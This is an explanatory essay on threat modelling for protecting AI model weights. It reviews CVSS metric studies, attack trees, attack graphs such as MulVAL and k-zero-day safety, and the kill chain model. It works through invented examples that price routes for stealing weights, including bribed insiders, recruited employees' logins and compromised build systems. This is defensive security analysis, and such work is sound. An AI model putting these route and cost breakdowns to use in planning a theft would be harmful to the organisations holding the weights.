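If severity scores captured what matters to an attacker, systems with worse scores should take less time to compromise. Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson (2012) tested this in *Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks*, using data from an international cyber defence exercise with more than 100 participants. They combined the CVSS scores of a system's flaws into one number in 18 different ways, and compared each result with the time attackers had needed for 34 successful attacks. The times came from records of network traffic and the logs of attackers and observers.

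None of the 18 metrics predicted the time accurately. Metrics that used more of the CVSS data did better, and those based only on the most severe flaw were less promising than those that considered every flaw. This fits the argument about alternatives, because a system with many flaws gives an attacker more options, which the score of its most severe flaw doesn't reflect.

The support is modest, though. With 34 attacks and 18 metrics, some of the differences may be due to chance. Holm and colleagues also analysed only successful attacks, so the data cannot show which systems would have resisted attack. And even a metric that includes every flaw on a system does not represent which flaws let an attacker reach others, so the study did not test a model of chains.

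The scores may also predict poorly for reasons other than chaining. *A Model for Predicting the Likelihood of Successful Exploitation* (Holm and Rodhe, 2020) summarises a study by Allodi and Massacci that measured how many of the flaws under real attack a given repair policy would have removed. Repairing by CVSS base score achieved a reduction of about 4 per cent, no better than picking flaws at random. Choosing flaws with a published demonstration exploit achieved up to 45 per cent, and choosing those in criminals' ready-made exploit kits up to 80 per cent. Much of what CVSS lacks is therefore information about what attackers have and use, which a better single-flaw rating could supply without modelling combinations.

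Holm and Rodhe's own experiment helps judge the assumption about repeated attempts. They ran automated attacks on 1,179 machines in a closed test network, matching known flaws with publicly available exploits. Of 5,839 attempts, 185 succeeded, or 3.2 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 3.2 per cent chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 96 per cent of the time. But all the successes came from 37 of the 194 exploits, one of which worked in 40 of its 53 attempts. The other 157 never worked, so repeating one of those would probably have gained an attacker very little. Holm and Rodhe add that each attempt can alert the victim and that a failed one sometimes crashes the target, which is why attackers generally avoid unreliable exploits.

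Some of the exploits required existing access to the machine, so Holm and Rodhe installed a back door first. They therefore measured the chance of a later step succeeding after the earlier one had, which RAND's table does not give. Four of these exploits worked at least once, and together those four succeeded in 6 of 36 attempts. By that standard, the 0.9 in the invented example overstates the attacker's chance of success. However, they left most of the exploits' settings at their defaults, and a skilled intruder would adjust them to the target. An intruder with an administrator's login also often needs no further exploit, because they can log in to the next system as its owner would.

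## How do attack trees find the cheapest combination?

In the previous section's three-stage example, the attacker needed one working vector from each of three pairs. Real weaknesses rarely combine so regularly, but an attack tree can represent other arrangements with ANDs and ORs. If every basic step has a price, a few additions and comparisons give the cheapest complete attack.

### Schneier's safe

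Engineers had long drawn similar diagrams, called fault trees, to work out how something like a braking system could fail. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier filed a patent application for attack trees in December 1996. He then explained the method in *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), a magazine article for programmers, using a safe as the example.

The attacker's goal, opening the safe, is at the top of the tree. Below it are four alternatives: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or installing it badly so that it will be easy to open later. OR joins these because any one of them is enough. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires the attacker to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud, so AND joins those two steps. A step that the analyst does not break down further is called a leaf.

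The analyst gives each leaf a cost and works upwards. An AND node costs the sum of its children, and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child. In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack without special equipment was a $20,000 bribe to somebody who knew the combination. If the owner paid this person more, so that the bribe rose to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe would rise only to $60,000, presumably because the attacker would hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

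### What a tree means

Schneier explained the rules by example without formally defining a tree, and other researchers criticized this, according to Mantel and Probst (2019). *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) supplied a formal definition. It defines an attack as a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal, and a tree as shorthand for the set of all such attacks, called an attack suite. A tree for entering a building might stand for three attacks: steal the key and open the door, force the lock and open the door, or pick the lock and open the door. Two trees with different shapes mean the same thing if they have the same attack suite.

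With this definition, Mauw and Oostdijk could work out when calculating up the tree gives the same answer as listing every attack and comparing them. The main condition is that the analyst can move an AND inside an OR without changing the result. Cost meets this condition because a + min(b, c) always equals min(a + b, a + c).

Some plausible rules fail this test. Suppose a defender wants to know the cost of blocking every attack on the building. Blocking an attack's cheapest step stops it, so AND would take the minimum, and OR would add the costs of stopping the alternatives. If blocking the door costs 3 and blocking each of the other steps costs 4, the tree gives 3, since blocking the door stops every attack. But the same rules give 9 when applied to the list of three attacks, because they count the cost of the door three times. An analyst therefore can't find the cheapest defence just by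 swapping the attacker's rules for AND and OR.

Mauw and Oostdijk left out the order of the steps. Later researchers added a third connector, the sequential AND, whose children must succeed one after the other. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), in *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, describe how to calculate with it, and set out the rules for other quantities besides cost. The most useful ones are these:

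| Quantity | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Add | Minimum |
| Shortest time, steps in parallel | Maximum | Minimum |
| Shortest time, steps in sequence | Add | Minimum |
| Lowest skill needed | Maximum | Minimum |
| Chance of the likeliest single attack | Multiply | Maximum |
| Chance that at least one attack works if the attacker tries everything | Multiply | One minus the product of the chances of failure |

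Both probability rules assume that the leaves are independent.

### The cheapest way to a set of weights

The following tree describes an invented AI company, with invented prices. Outside attackers have to gain access to the weights and then remove a copy. Alternatively, a single insider with the rights to do both could steal them.

- Obtain a copy of the weights (OR)
  - Outside operation (AND)
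    - Gain access (OR)
      - Remote exploitation: $2.0 million
      - A recruited employee's login: $0.3 million
    - Remove the copy (OR)
      - Transfer over the network: $3.0 million
      - A technician: $0.6 million
  - Single insider with both rights: $4.0 million

The cheapest access costs $0.3 million and the cheapest removal $0.6 million, so the outside operation costs $0.9 million. This is less than the $4.0 million for the single insider, so the whole goal also costs $0.9 million. The attack suite contains five routes:

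| Route | Cost | Lowest class that can afford it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's login and technician | $0.9 million | OC3 |
| Remote exploitation and technician | $2.6 million | OC4 |
| Employee's login and network transfer | $3.3 million | OC4 |
| Single insider | $4.0 million | OC4 |
| Remote exploitation and network transfer | $5.0 million | OC4 |

A list would contain the same five vectors at $0.3, $0.6, $2.0, $3.0 and $4.0 million, but not the $0.9 million cost of combining the first two. Those two look affordable to almost anybody with money, but neither produces a stolen copy on its own. The only vector that does costs $4.0 million, four times the OC3 budget of $1 million. A company that priced its vectors one at a time could therefore reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that criminal syndicates can't afford to steal its weights.

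The purely remote route is the most expensive in this example, even though remote hacking is the obvious thing for a technology company to worry about. If the company made remote exploitation impossible, the cheapest theft would still cost $0.9 million. If it made the employee's login useless instead, the cost would rise to $2.6 million, and if it stopped the technician, to $3.3 million. Stopping both would raise the cost to $4.0 million, the price of the single insider. Schneier found something similar in his tree for the email encryption program PGP. Users argued about the length of their encryption keys, while an attacker could much more easily record what they typed.

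Doing the steps one after another doesn't change the total cost, but it can make the attack take longer. Suppose that recruiting the employee takes three months and recruiting the technician takes four. An attacker who can do both at once needs four months. If the attacker approaches the technician only after the login has worked, the operation takes seven months, which may be too long for an OC3 group that has "several months".

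### When one leaf serves two branches

The simple rules assume that every leaf belongs to only one branch. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) shows how they can fail when branches share a leaf. In its example, an attacker who wants to enter an office must pass a turnstile, by distracting the guard for $30 or forging a badge for $100, and then get through a door, by following an employee in for $80 or using a forged badge. Adding the cheaper option at each obstacle gives $110, but one forged badge works for both, so the real minimum is $100. The simple rules miss this because the badge is not the cheapest way past either obstacle alone.

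If the badge works only once, $110 is correct. The analyst therefore has to decide whether the attacker can reuse a step, which may not be clear from a drawing that has the same label in two places.

This can easily happen in a tree for model weights. Suppose the insider with both rights would accept $0.7 million instead of $4.0 million. The tree above gives the insider a separate branch, so the simple rules correctly lower the cost of the goal to $0.7 million. But an analyst who considered access and removal separately might list the insider under each. Access would still cost $0.3 million and removal $0.6 million, so the tree would still give $0.9 million.

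Treating a shared step as separate steps can overstate the lowest cost of an attack but never understate it, so the error can only make the company look safer than it is. With probabilities, the error can go in either direction. If two steps both depend only on one login that the attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting, the correct probability is 50 per cent, but the simple rule gives 25 per cent if the steps are joined by AND and 75 per cent if they are joined by OR. The lowest skill needed is unaffected, since the maximum or minimum of a number and itself is the same number.

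An exact method has to count each shared leaf only once. The most direct method checks every combination of leaves. Five leaves have only 32 combinations, but a tree with RAND's 38 vectors as leaves would have about 275 billion. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a binary decision diagram. It goes through the leaves in a fixed order, branches on whether the attacker performs each one, and merges branches whose remaining possibilities are identical. The calculation then visits each point in the diagram once. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg instead keep more information at each stage. For the office, they record the cost of getting past neither obstacle ($0), only the turnstile ($30), only the door ($80) and both ($100), so the badge is still an option when the calculation combines the two branches.

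Neither method is fast for every tree. A decision diagram can grow exponentially with the number of leaves, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues proved that finding even the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when branches share leaves, which means no known method stays fast on all large cases. In practice, diagrams are often compact, and an analyst can solve any part of the tree separately if it connects to the rest only through its top node. In 2022, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues described efficient analysis of trees with both shared leaves and sequential ANDs as an open problem.

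### Cost against probability and damage

An attacker would not necessarily choose the cheapest attack. Suppose the vectors in the weights tree have these chances of working: 20 per cent for remote exploitation, 50 for the employee's login, 10 for the network transfer, 40 for the technician and 10 for the single insider. The last rule in the table above then gives a 35 per cent chance of theft. Achieving that chance requires trying all five vectors, which costs $9.9 million if the attacker pays for everything in advance. The $0.9 million route works only 20 per cent of the time. A company that reported "$0.9 million" and "35 per cent" together would be combining the cost of one attack with the chance of success of another.

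A Pareto front avoids this by listing only the choices that no other choice beats on both cost and probability:

| Vectors the attacker pays for | Cost | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Login, technician | $0.9 million | 20% |
| Login, technician, remote exploitation | $2.9 million | 24% |
| Login, technician, single insider | $4.9 million | 28% |
| Login, technician, remote exploitation, single insider | $6.9 million | 32% |
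| All five | $9.9 million | 35% |

After the first $0.9 million, another $9 million adds only 15 percentage points. This partly reflects the assumption that all attackers are equally good at each step, which probably doesn't hold for a state intelligence agency.

*Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) weighs the cost of attacks against the damage they do, including damage from attacks that fall short of the goal. In its factory example, a cyberattack costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage by stopping production. Forcing a door costs 2 units and does $10,000 of damage. Placing a bomb inside after forcing the door costs another 3 units and brings the damage from those two steps to $310,000. Because the door and bomb together cost 5 units, an attacker with only 4 does the most damage by combining the cyberattack with the forced door, for $210,000.

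It seems useful for AI companies to assign value to more than the weights in an attack tree, because an intruder who reaches the weights but can't remove terabytes of data may still leave with research know-how, which is far more compact. In a tree where only the weights have value, this intrusion would count as a complete failure.

The extra information makes the calculation harder. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga proved that even the simplest version of the problem is NP-complete. Still, their method for trees without shared leaves reduced some calculations from hours to less than a tenth of a second. They translate trees with shared leaves into an integer linear programme, a standard type of optimisation problem for which good software exists, but this works only if every step is certain to succeed.

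### How far to trust the answer

The prices are guesses, and how much this matters depends on the question. In the weights tree, the login and the technician remain the cheapest route unless the login costs more than $2.0 million or the technician more than $3.0 million, several times the original estimates. But if either costs just over $0.1 million more than expected, the route no longer fits the OC3 budget. The tree is therefore fairly good evidence about which route to close first, but poor evidence about who can afford it. Even the ranking would change if the analyst had underestimated both prices by a factor of five, because the single insider would then be the cheapest route.

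Prices also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, an extract from a book on securing servers, assumes in its example that the attacker hires other people for each task. For a skilled hacker, time might be a better measure than money. Because trees are quick to make, the extract recommends drawing several for different attackers.

Schneier expected the values in an attack tree to change as attacks became easier. For example, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* cut the estimated time for moving a model's weights out from months to days. If a discovery like that halved the price of the network transfer in the weights tree, the purely remote route would fall from $5.0 million to $3.5 million, while the cheapest route would stay at $0.9 million. Recalculating the tree takes a minute once someone notices that the leaf is out of date.

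A more serious problem is that a tree contains only the attacks that analysts think of. Forgetting an attack can make the calculated minimum cost too high but never too low, so this error can only make the system look safer than it is. Forgetting a step that an attack requires, however, makes that attack look too cheap. Schneier admitted that analysts forget attacks, and advised giving the tree to somebody else to extend, over several months if necessary. This helps with ordinary oversights but does little about techniques that only intelligence agencies know, although RAND's lists have the same weakness.

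British government guidance treats drawing attack trees as a repeated group exercise. The Central Digital and Data Office's *Performing threat modelling* recommends that security specialists lead the work, with input from the team that builds the service. GDS, the government's digital service, recommends holding attack-tree workshops during the design phase, while changes are presumably still cheap, and continuing the exercise afterwards. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) included attack trees in its risk management toolbox. The NCSC also advises organisations to examine both individual components and the system as a whole, whereas a vector list mainly covers individual components.

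According to *Attack Trees Workshop*, notes from a 2017 session, Britain's Student Loans Company found it had no process for discovering risks and wanted one that people could write down, criticise and repeat. An attack tree with doubtful numbers can still meet these more modest requirements, because a colleague can point to the leaf they disagree with.

Trees also become unwieldy. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2* recommends starting with broad, conceptual nodes and adding detail later. Schneier suggested reusing finished trees as parts of larger ones, so that an analyst needs only the value at the top of each part. Reuse is sensible for a lock or an encryption program, but it hides leaves that the parts share. If one department reports that access costs $0.3 million and another reports that removal costs $0.6 million, nobody will see that one insider could do both for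 $0.7 million.

Language models can now do much of the work of drawing attack trees. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code and produces attack trees with suggested defences. For seven sample applications, it produced 116 to 333 steps per application, about 240 on average. A run cost $7.78 and took nine minutes on average. A panel of language models scored the trees 0.64 on average, where 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. A single request to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the system uses, cost $1.33 and scored 0.59, but produced only 87 steps on average.

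This makes it much easier to look for forgotten attacks, and newer models would probably do better. Leo and colleagues still require an expert to review the trees before anybody relies on them, and they chose applications small enough to review in one sitting. The system also estimates each step's chance of success, starting from features such as its type and its depth in the tree, so these numbers are guesses too. Because the system builds a separate tree for each threat in parallel, it models a stolen account twice if two attacks use it.

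Whoever draws the tree also has to check that the combinations are possible. The weights tree allows either kind of access to be combined with either kind of removal. If the employee's login opens a copy on a research server in one building and the technician works in another, the $0.9 million route does not exist, even though the arithmetic is correct. An attack graph adds a record of where each step leaves the attacker, which the tree lacks.

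## How do attack graphs reveal routes that a list does not show?

To build an attack graph, an analyst describes the machines in a network, who has permission to do what, the known vulnerabilities, and the rules for how an attacker can turn one kind of access into another. Software, or a person with enough time, can then join these steps into complete routes, some of which may surprise the people who run the network.

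### Eight routes through a small network

The following table describes an invented AI company. In each row, an attacker who controls the place on the left can take over any of the places on the right. The build system turns source code into the programs that other machines run, and the inference servers run the model for customers.

| From | To |
|---|---|
| Outside the company | Employee laptop; vendor account |
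| Employee laptop | Build system; research cluster |
| Vendor account | Inference servers |
| Build system | Research cluster; inference servers |
| Research cluster | Weight store |
| Inference servers | Weight store |
| Weight store | A copy sent over the network; a copy carried out of the building |

A list would contain these eleven connections as eleven entries. An outsider who follows them can reach the weight store in four ways:

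1. Laptop, research cluster, weight store
2. Laptop, build system, research cluster, weight store
3. Laptop, build system, inference servers, weight store
4. Vendor account, inference servers, weight store

Each of these can end with either exit, so there are eight routes.

Suppose the company closes the connection from the laptop to the research cluster, the most direct way from an employee's machine to the weights. This removes the first way in, with both of its exits, and leaves six routes. An attacker who controls an employee's laptop can still reach the same cluster through the build system, even though the company could now mark the connection as fixed on a list.

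A new permission can also add several routes at once. If an engineer in the original network lets the vendor account start jobs on the build system, the list grows by one entry, but the number of routes rises from eight to twelve. The number of routes doesn't measure risk, though, because one easy route may be worse than eight hard ones.

### From hand drawing to software

Red teams, testers who play the part of attackers, used to draw attack graphs by hand. *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (Phillips and Swiler, 1998) proposed a tool that would find the paths that are likely to succeed or require little effort, for attackers outside or inside the network. In 2002, Sheyner and colleagues published an automatic method that uses model checking, a technique engineers developed to check whether something like a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. *Information Assurance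 Science and Engineering Project* (Longstaff and Wing, 2004) describes the method in full.

In this method, a state describes everything relevant at one moment, including which services run where, which machines can connect to each other and what rights the attacker has on each. An attack step has preconditions and effects, and moves the network from one state to another. The analyst gives the model checker a rule, for example that the attacker must never gain administrator rights on the database machine. An ordinary model checker looks for a single sequence of steps that breaks the rule, but Sheyner and colleagues modified one to return every such sequence.

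Sheyner and colleagues applied an attack graph to two machines behind a firewall. A detection system watched the traffic from outside, but not the traffic between the machines. They assigned each step an arbitrary chance of detection and calculated the intruder's best strategy, which was to take over the first machine and attack the database machine from there. The detection system would notice the first step 80 per cent of the time and the later ones never, so the intruder had a 20 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed. Under these assumptions, monitoring the link between the machines reduced that chance to 2.5 per cent, while putting a detector on the database machine instead reduced it only to 16 per cent. A list of flaws would not show the value of monitoring the link, because an ordinary connection between two machines isn't a flaw.

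This method is hard to scale because the number of states can double with every yes-or-no fact the analyst adds. Even the two-machine example had 2⁹¹ conceivable states, although the attacker could reach only 101 of them and the analysis took five seconds. When Sheyner and colleagues added two machines, four attack steps and some further flaws, the number of reachable states rose to 6,190 and the analysis took two hours. Model checking took only five minutes, and they attributed the rest to their own slow code for producing the graph. Better code would have saved most of the two hours, but it would not have changed the sixtyfold increase in reachable states.

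### Assuming that attackers keep what they gain

In 2002, Ammann and colleagues got around this problem by assuming that an attacker never loses access once they have gained it, an assumption called monotonicity. The order in which the attacker gains access then doesn't matter, so the software only has to work out once whether the attacker can reach each place.

The invented company has six places between the outside and the two exits. An attacker could hold 28 different combinations of them, and a model checker would treat each combination as a separate state. With monotonicity, there are only six facts to establish. Twenty more places could multiply the number of combinations by up to about a million, but would add only twenty facts.

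Real intruders sometimes lose access, for instance when an exploit crashes its target or the company resets a password. *Rule-Based Topological Vulnerability Analysis* objects that methods based on monotonicity, the assumption that intruders never lose access, cannot represent real-world situations. It offers a more expressive method that is still faster than model checking. For a company that wants to know which routes exist, the assumption at least errs on the safe side, because it can add routes that would fail in practice but can't remove any that the rules would otherwise allow. It is less suitable for questions about time, because a monotonic graph is the same whether a company removes intruders within a day or takes a year to notice them.

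MulVAL, the best-known tool of this kind, is built on a logic programming language (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005). Scanning software supplies facts about the flaws and settings on each machine. Firewalls and administrators supply other facts, and the administrators also state who should be allowed to use which data. MulVAL then applies 24 general rules. One rule is that if a program has a flaw that an attacker can exploit remotely, and the attacker can send traffic to that program, then the attacker can run code with the program's rights. The rules describe kinds of attack, so a newly discovered flaw usually requires adding a fact but no new rules.

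Once the scans were complete, MulVAL took about 16 seconds to analyse 2,000 machines. Ou, Boyer and McQueen later used it in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* to draw graphs of how each gain an attacker makes depends on earlier ones. The size of these graphs is always polynomial in the size of the network, so they avoid the explosion in size that occurred with Sheyner's tool.

In one test case for MulVAL, a web server and a file server each had a flaw, and the tool found that an attacker could read confidential plans on a third machine, a workstation. The attacker would go from the web server to the file server and alter the programs stored there. The workstation ran those programs every day, so a user would eventually start one and let the attacker in. This last step required no flaw on the workstation. The administrators had deliberately shared the programs to avoid installing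 them on each machine.

Ou and colleagues also ran MulVAL on part of a real network with 700 users. The scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one gave outsiders a way in. After the administrators patched it, MulVAL found no remaining violations of their policy, so they could leave the other three alone and avoid a disruptive restart. A graph can therefore also show which flaws on a list do not give attackers a route.

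However, this result depended on trusting everybody with an account. The three remaining flaws worked only for somebody who was already logged in, and an outsider could have logged in with one stolen password. Among 700 users, a stolen password is quite likely at some point.

### Updating the odds during an intrusion

MulVAL's basic analysis determines only whether an attacker can reach each machine. After an alarm, security staff want to know which machines the intruder probably controls already. Poolsappasit, Dewri and Ray add probabilities to the graph for this purpose in *Dynamic Security Risk Management Using Bayesian Attack Graphs*.

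In a Bayesian attack graph, each point is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the attacker controls the build system". The administrator estimates the probability of each entry point. Every other point has a table giving its probability for each combination of true and false values of the points leading to it. The tables follow the same AND and OR rules as probabilities in an attack tree, except that an exploit counts only if the point it starts from is true. So with AND, a point's probability is zero unless all the points leading to it are true.

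Take the inference servers in the invented company, which an attacker can reach from the build system or the vendor account. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that an attacker controls the build system and, independently, a 10 per cent chance that an attacker controls the vendor account. From either one, an attempt to take over the inference servers works half the time. The chance that an attacker controls the servers is then

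1 − (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5 per cent.

If staff find an intruder on the inference servers, they can use Bayes' rule to work backwards. An intruder who controlled the build system would have had a 52.5 per cent chance of getting to the servers, counting both ways in. The probability that the build system is in the intruder's hands is now 0.2 × 0.525 ÷ 0.145, or 72 per cent. The same calculation gives the other figures:

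| What the staff have found | Build system | Vendor account | Inference servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | 20% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Intruder in the vendor account | 20% | 100% | 55% |
| Intruder on the inference servers | 72% | 38% | 100% |
| Intruder in both | 27% | 100% | 100% |

Finding an intruder on the servers raises the probability that the build system was compromised to 72 per cent, which is a reason to check it first. If the intruder turns out to have entered through the vendor account, that probability falls to 27 per cent, because the vendor account already explains the intrusion. An analyst with only a list of separate ratings would have no basis for either revision.

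The calculation can mislead investigators when the graph is incomplete. Suppose staff find the intruder on the inference servers and then establish that the build system is clean. The model now gives a 100 per cent probability that the intruder came through the vendor account, because the graph contains no other way in. If the intruder actually got in through a bribed administrator, investigators who relied on the model would be certain of the wrong route.

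The probabilities are also poorly supported. Poolsappasit and colleagues derive the probability that an exploit works from CVSS scores, which are not probabilities, and use an administrator's subjective estimates for the entry points. Whether a probability rises or falls is probably more reliable than its size.

### Counting unknown flaws

Nobody can estimate a probability for a flaw that nobody has found, so *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) instead counts how many different zero-days an attacker needs for each sequence of steps that reaches the asset. A flaw that the attacker uses twice counts only once. The smallest count is k. If k is 2 and the graph is correct, an attacker with a single zero-day cannot reach the asset.

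The paper's opening example has two machines with no known flaws, so a scanner or an ordinary attack graph would show the network as safe. But both machines run the same remote login program, so an attacker with one zero-day in it could take over the first machine and then use the same flaw on the second. If the first machine accepts logins only from approved addresses, the attacker needs another zero-day to bypass this restriction, and k, the number of different zero-days needed, rises from 1 to 2.

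For the invented AI company, assume the attacker needs one zero-day to take over each place on the way and none to take the copy out. The table's second column applies if every place runs different software, and the third applies if the research cluster and the weight store use the same login program.

| Way to the weight store | Zero-days, all software different | Zero-days, shared login program |
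|---|---|---|
| Laptop, research cluster | 3 | 2 |
| Vendor account, inference servers | 3 | 3 |
| Laptop, build system, research cluster | 4 | 3 |
| Laptop, build system, inference servers | 4 | 4 |
| **k (the smallest)** | **3** | **2** |

This matters for RAND's requirement that security layers be independent. Two layers that rely on the same login program add only one to k, even if a diagram shows them as separate.

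Stolen passwords and insiders reduce k much more than shared software does. If the attacker has a stolen password and needs no flaw to control the laptop, k in the third column falls to 1. If an employee with access to the weight store cooperates, it falls to 0. Wang and colleagues treat insiders and user mistakes as starting conditions that the analyst must assume. They warn that assuming an insider on every machine gives a trivial result, because no network would then be safe against even one zero-day. The value of k for a weight store may therefore depend more on where the analyst assumes insiders than on the software.

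The measure also treats all flaws as equally hard to find. A k of 2 or 3 gives little assurance against an OC4 operation, which RAND expects to have many zero-days. Wang and colleagues point out that Stuxnet, a computer worm that targeted industrial control systems, used four zero-days.

The measure seems more useful for comparing designs. In one case study, Wang and colleagues add a backup server to a network where the attacker needs two zero-days (k = 2). Depending on where they place the backup, k stays at 2, falls to 1 because the backup opens a new path to the original server, or rises to 3. The rise applies to an attacker who has to control both machines, for example to destroy the data. A thief needs only one copy, so an extra copy of a company's model weights can make theft easier but never harder, unless the company changes something else at the same time.

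Finding the exact value of k is NP-hard, although checking whether it reaches a small fixed threshold is much quicker. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, by Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, raises the more practical objection that the measure assumes a complete attack graph. If the graph omits even one connection, the true k could be lower than the calculated value.

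### MulVAL against two teams of attackers

InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* describes an attack graph as a map of "all possible paths of multistep penetration into a network". In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) compared such a map with what attackers managed to do, and believed they were the first to do so.

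A test of the attack graph tool MulVAL used 199 virtual machines belonging to eight fictitious organisations. A commercial scanner checked the machines for flaws, and MulVAL predicted which ones an attacker from the internet could fully control. Two teams then attacked for 48 hours in search of secret keys, without knowing which machines held them. One team was made up of researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency, and the other of security specialists from the Swedish armed forces. The teams used only publicly available tools and known exploits, and gained control of 40 machines.

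| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Machines the teams took over |
|---|---|---|
| Full control possible | 80 | 6 (8%) |
| Full control impossible | 119 | 34 (29%) |

The teams were more than three times as likely to succeed on a machine that MulVAL had declared safe as on one it had declared vulnerable. MulVAL was right about 91 of the 199 machines (46 per cent). A prediction that the teams would fail on every machine would have been right about 159 (80 per cent).

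Sommestad and Sandström traced the 34 missed machines to two causes. On each machine, the scanner had overlooked the flaw that the attackers used. When they added these flaws by hand, MulVAL got only seven more machines right. For the other 27, it wrongly treated a remote attack as giving the intruder only an ordinary user's rights, when these flaws gave full control immediately. With both errors corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 successful attacks. Counting any level of access as a success also captured all 40, but MulVAL then flagged the vast majority of the other machines too.

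MulVAL predicted poorly, though not as poorly as some of the figures suggest. A single old flaw that the scanner missed accounted for 24 of the 40 machines, so many of the 34 misses had the same cause. The 74 machines that MulVAL flagged and the teams did not take over are weak evidence against it, since the teams might have succeeded with more time. The machines were unusually out of date, and scripted users opened every attachment, but Sommestad and Sandström argue that well-known flaws should have made prediction easier.

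They see little reason to doubt the logic of such tools, which will most likely give correct answers if the input is correct. Correct input is hard to get, however. An earlier study they cite found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. Holm and colleagues had already shown that severity scores predict attackers' progress poorly, and joining flaws into a graph does not fix this if the data about each flaw are wrong or missing.

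MulVAL also found 495,360 attack paths in these eight small organisations, far more than anybody could read. An AI developer would probably do better to start with a graph of the systems around the weights, where staff can check each entry by hand, than with a scan of the whole company. In either case, a result of "impossible" means only that the tool found no route through the systems listed in the inventory.

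### Steps that a scanner cannot find

A network scanner would miss some of the connections in the invented company. It cannot detect that somebody could carry a copy out of the building, so a graph built from its results would omit four of the eight routes. If the scanner also missed the vendor account because another firm manages that account, the graph would show only three.

MulVAL can represent people in a simple way. An analyst can mark a user as likely to fall for deception, as Sommestad and Sandström did for the machines with scripted users. The 24 rules that Ou and colleagues describe cover software flaws, files and network connections, but not bribery or physical access. The method doesn't exclude these, because a step in an attack graph is defined only by what it requires and what the attacker gains from it. For example, the precondition could be a technician with a key to the server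 room and a reason to cooperate, and the result could be a copy outside the building.

A company can list everybody who has such a key, but it can't scan for who would accept a bribe. The cautious approach is to assume that any one of them might and see which routes this opens. The graph will then distinguish a door that one person can open from a door that requires two, because the second has two preconditions joined by AND. This is more useful than assuming that everybody is corrupt at once.

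Language models could make it easier to collect these steps. ThreatForest, described in the previous section, draws attack trees from source code, and a similar system might also read access lists and supplier contracts. For a graph that guides the protection of model weights, comparing its predictions with the routes attackers take when they try to break in, the test that MulVAL failed, would be a better test than using a panel of language models.

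A developer that did this would have good reason not to publish the graph, since intruders could use it to find a way to the weights. The developer could still publish the value of k for the weight store, the assumptions about insiders behind that value, and the share of its testers' successful routes that were not already on the graph.

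## What do kill-chain models add by putting steps in order?

A kill chain follows one intrusion from the first research to the theft, while an attack graph shows which routes through a network exist. When defenders notice an intruder, the order of the steps helps them work out what the intruder has already done and will probably do next. The best-known model comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, whose security team had been studying targeted intrusion attempts since at least 2004.

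### Lockheed Martin's seven phases

*Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the procedure of finding a target, fixing its location, tracking it, choosing a suitable weapon, engaging it and assessing the result. The military calls this a chain because a failure at any point interrupts the whole process. The paper applied the idea to intruders, whose chain the defender tries to break. Lockheed Martin later branded the model the Cyber Kill Chain, according to *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling*.

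| Phase | What the intruder does | One of the defences listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for instance from conference websites | Analysis of visits to the company's website |
| Weaponisation | Packs an exploit and a remote-access program into a file | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target, usually by email, website or USB stick | Vigilant users |
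| Exploitation | Runs the code through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Patching |
| Installation | Installs a back door to keep access | Antivirus software |
| Command and control | Connects the back door to an outside server and operates it by hand | Firewall rules |
| Actions on objectives | Steals data, or moves on to other machines | Audit logs and decoy systems |

Hutchins and colleagues' central claim is that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". In an attack tree, the seven phases would be joined by AND, so the claim is correct for a single attempt in which the intruder has no substitute for the blocked step. But persistent intruders try again. Hutchins and colleagues argue that this repetition is a weakness, because replacing every tool and server for each attempt would be uneconomical, and defenders can use whatever is reused to detect the next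 attempt. They conclude that persistent intruders have no inherent advantage as long as defenders adapt faster.

The order of the phases also guides the investigation. If staff discover a back door, they can assume that delivery and exploitation have succeeded, and should work backwards to find out how. Otherwise they may remove the back door but remain open to the same delivery. If they block an email at delivery, they should still work forwards and examine what the attachment would have done, because it may contain an unknown exploit that the intruder could deliver another way.

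### Three emails in March 2009

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts against Lockheed Martin. On 3 March 2009, five employees received an email about an aerospace conference with a malicious PDF attached. The PDF exploited a flaw that the vendor had announced but not yet patched. A second email, about a missile defence conference, arrived the next day. It came from the same address and used the same exploit and back door, so the defenders recognised and blocked it.

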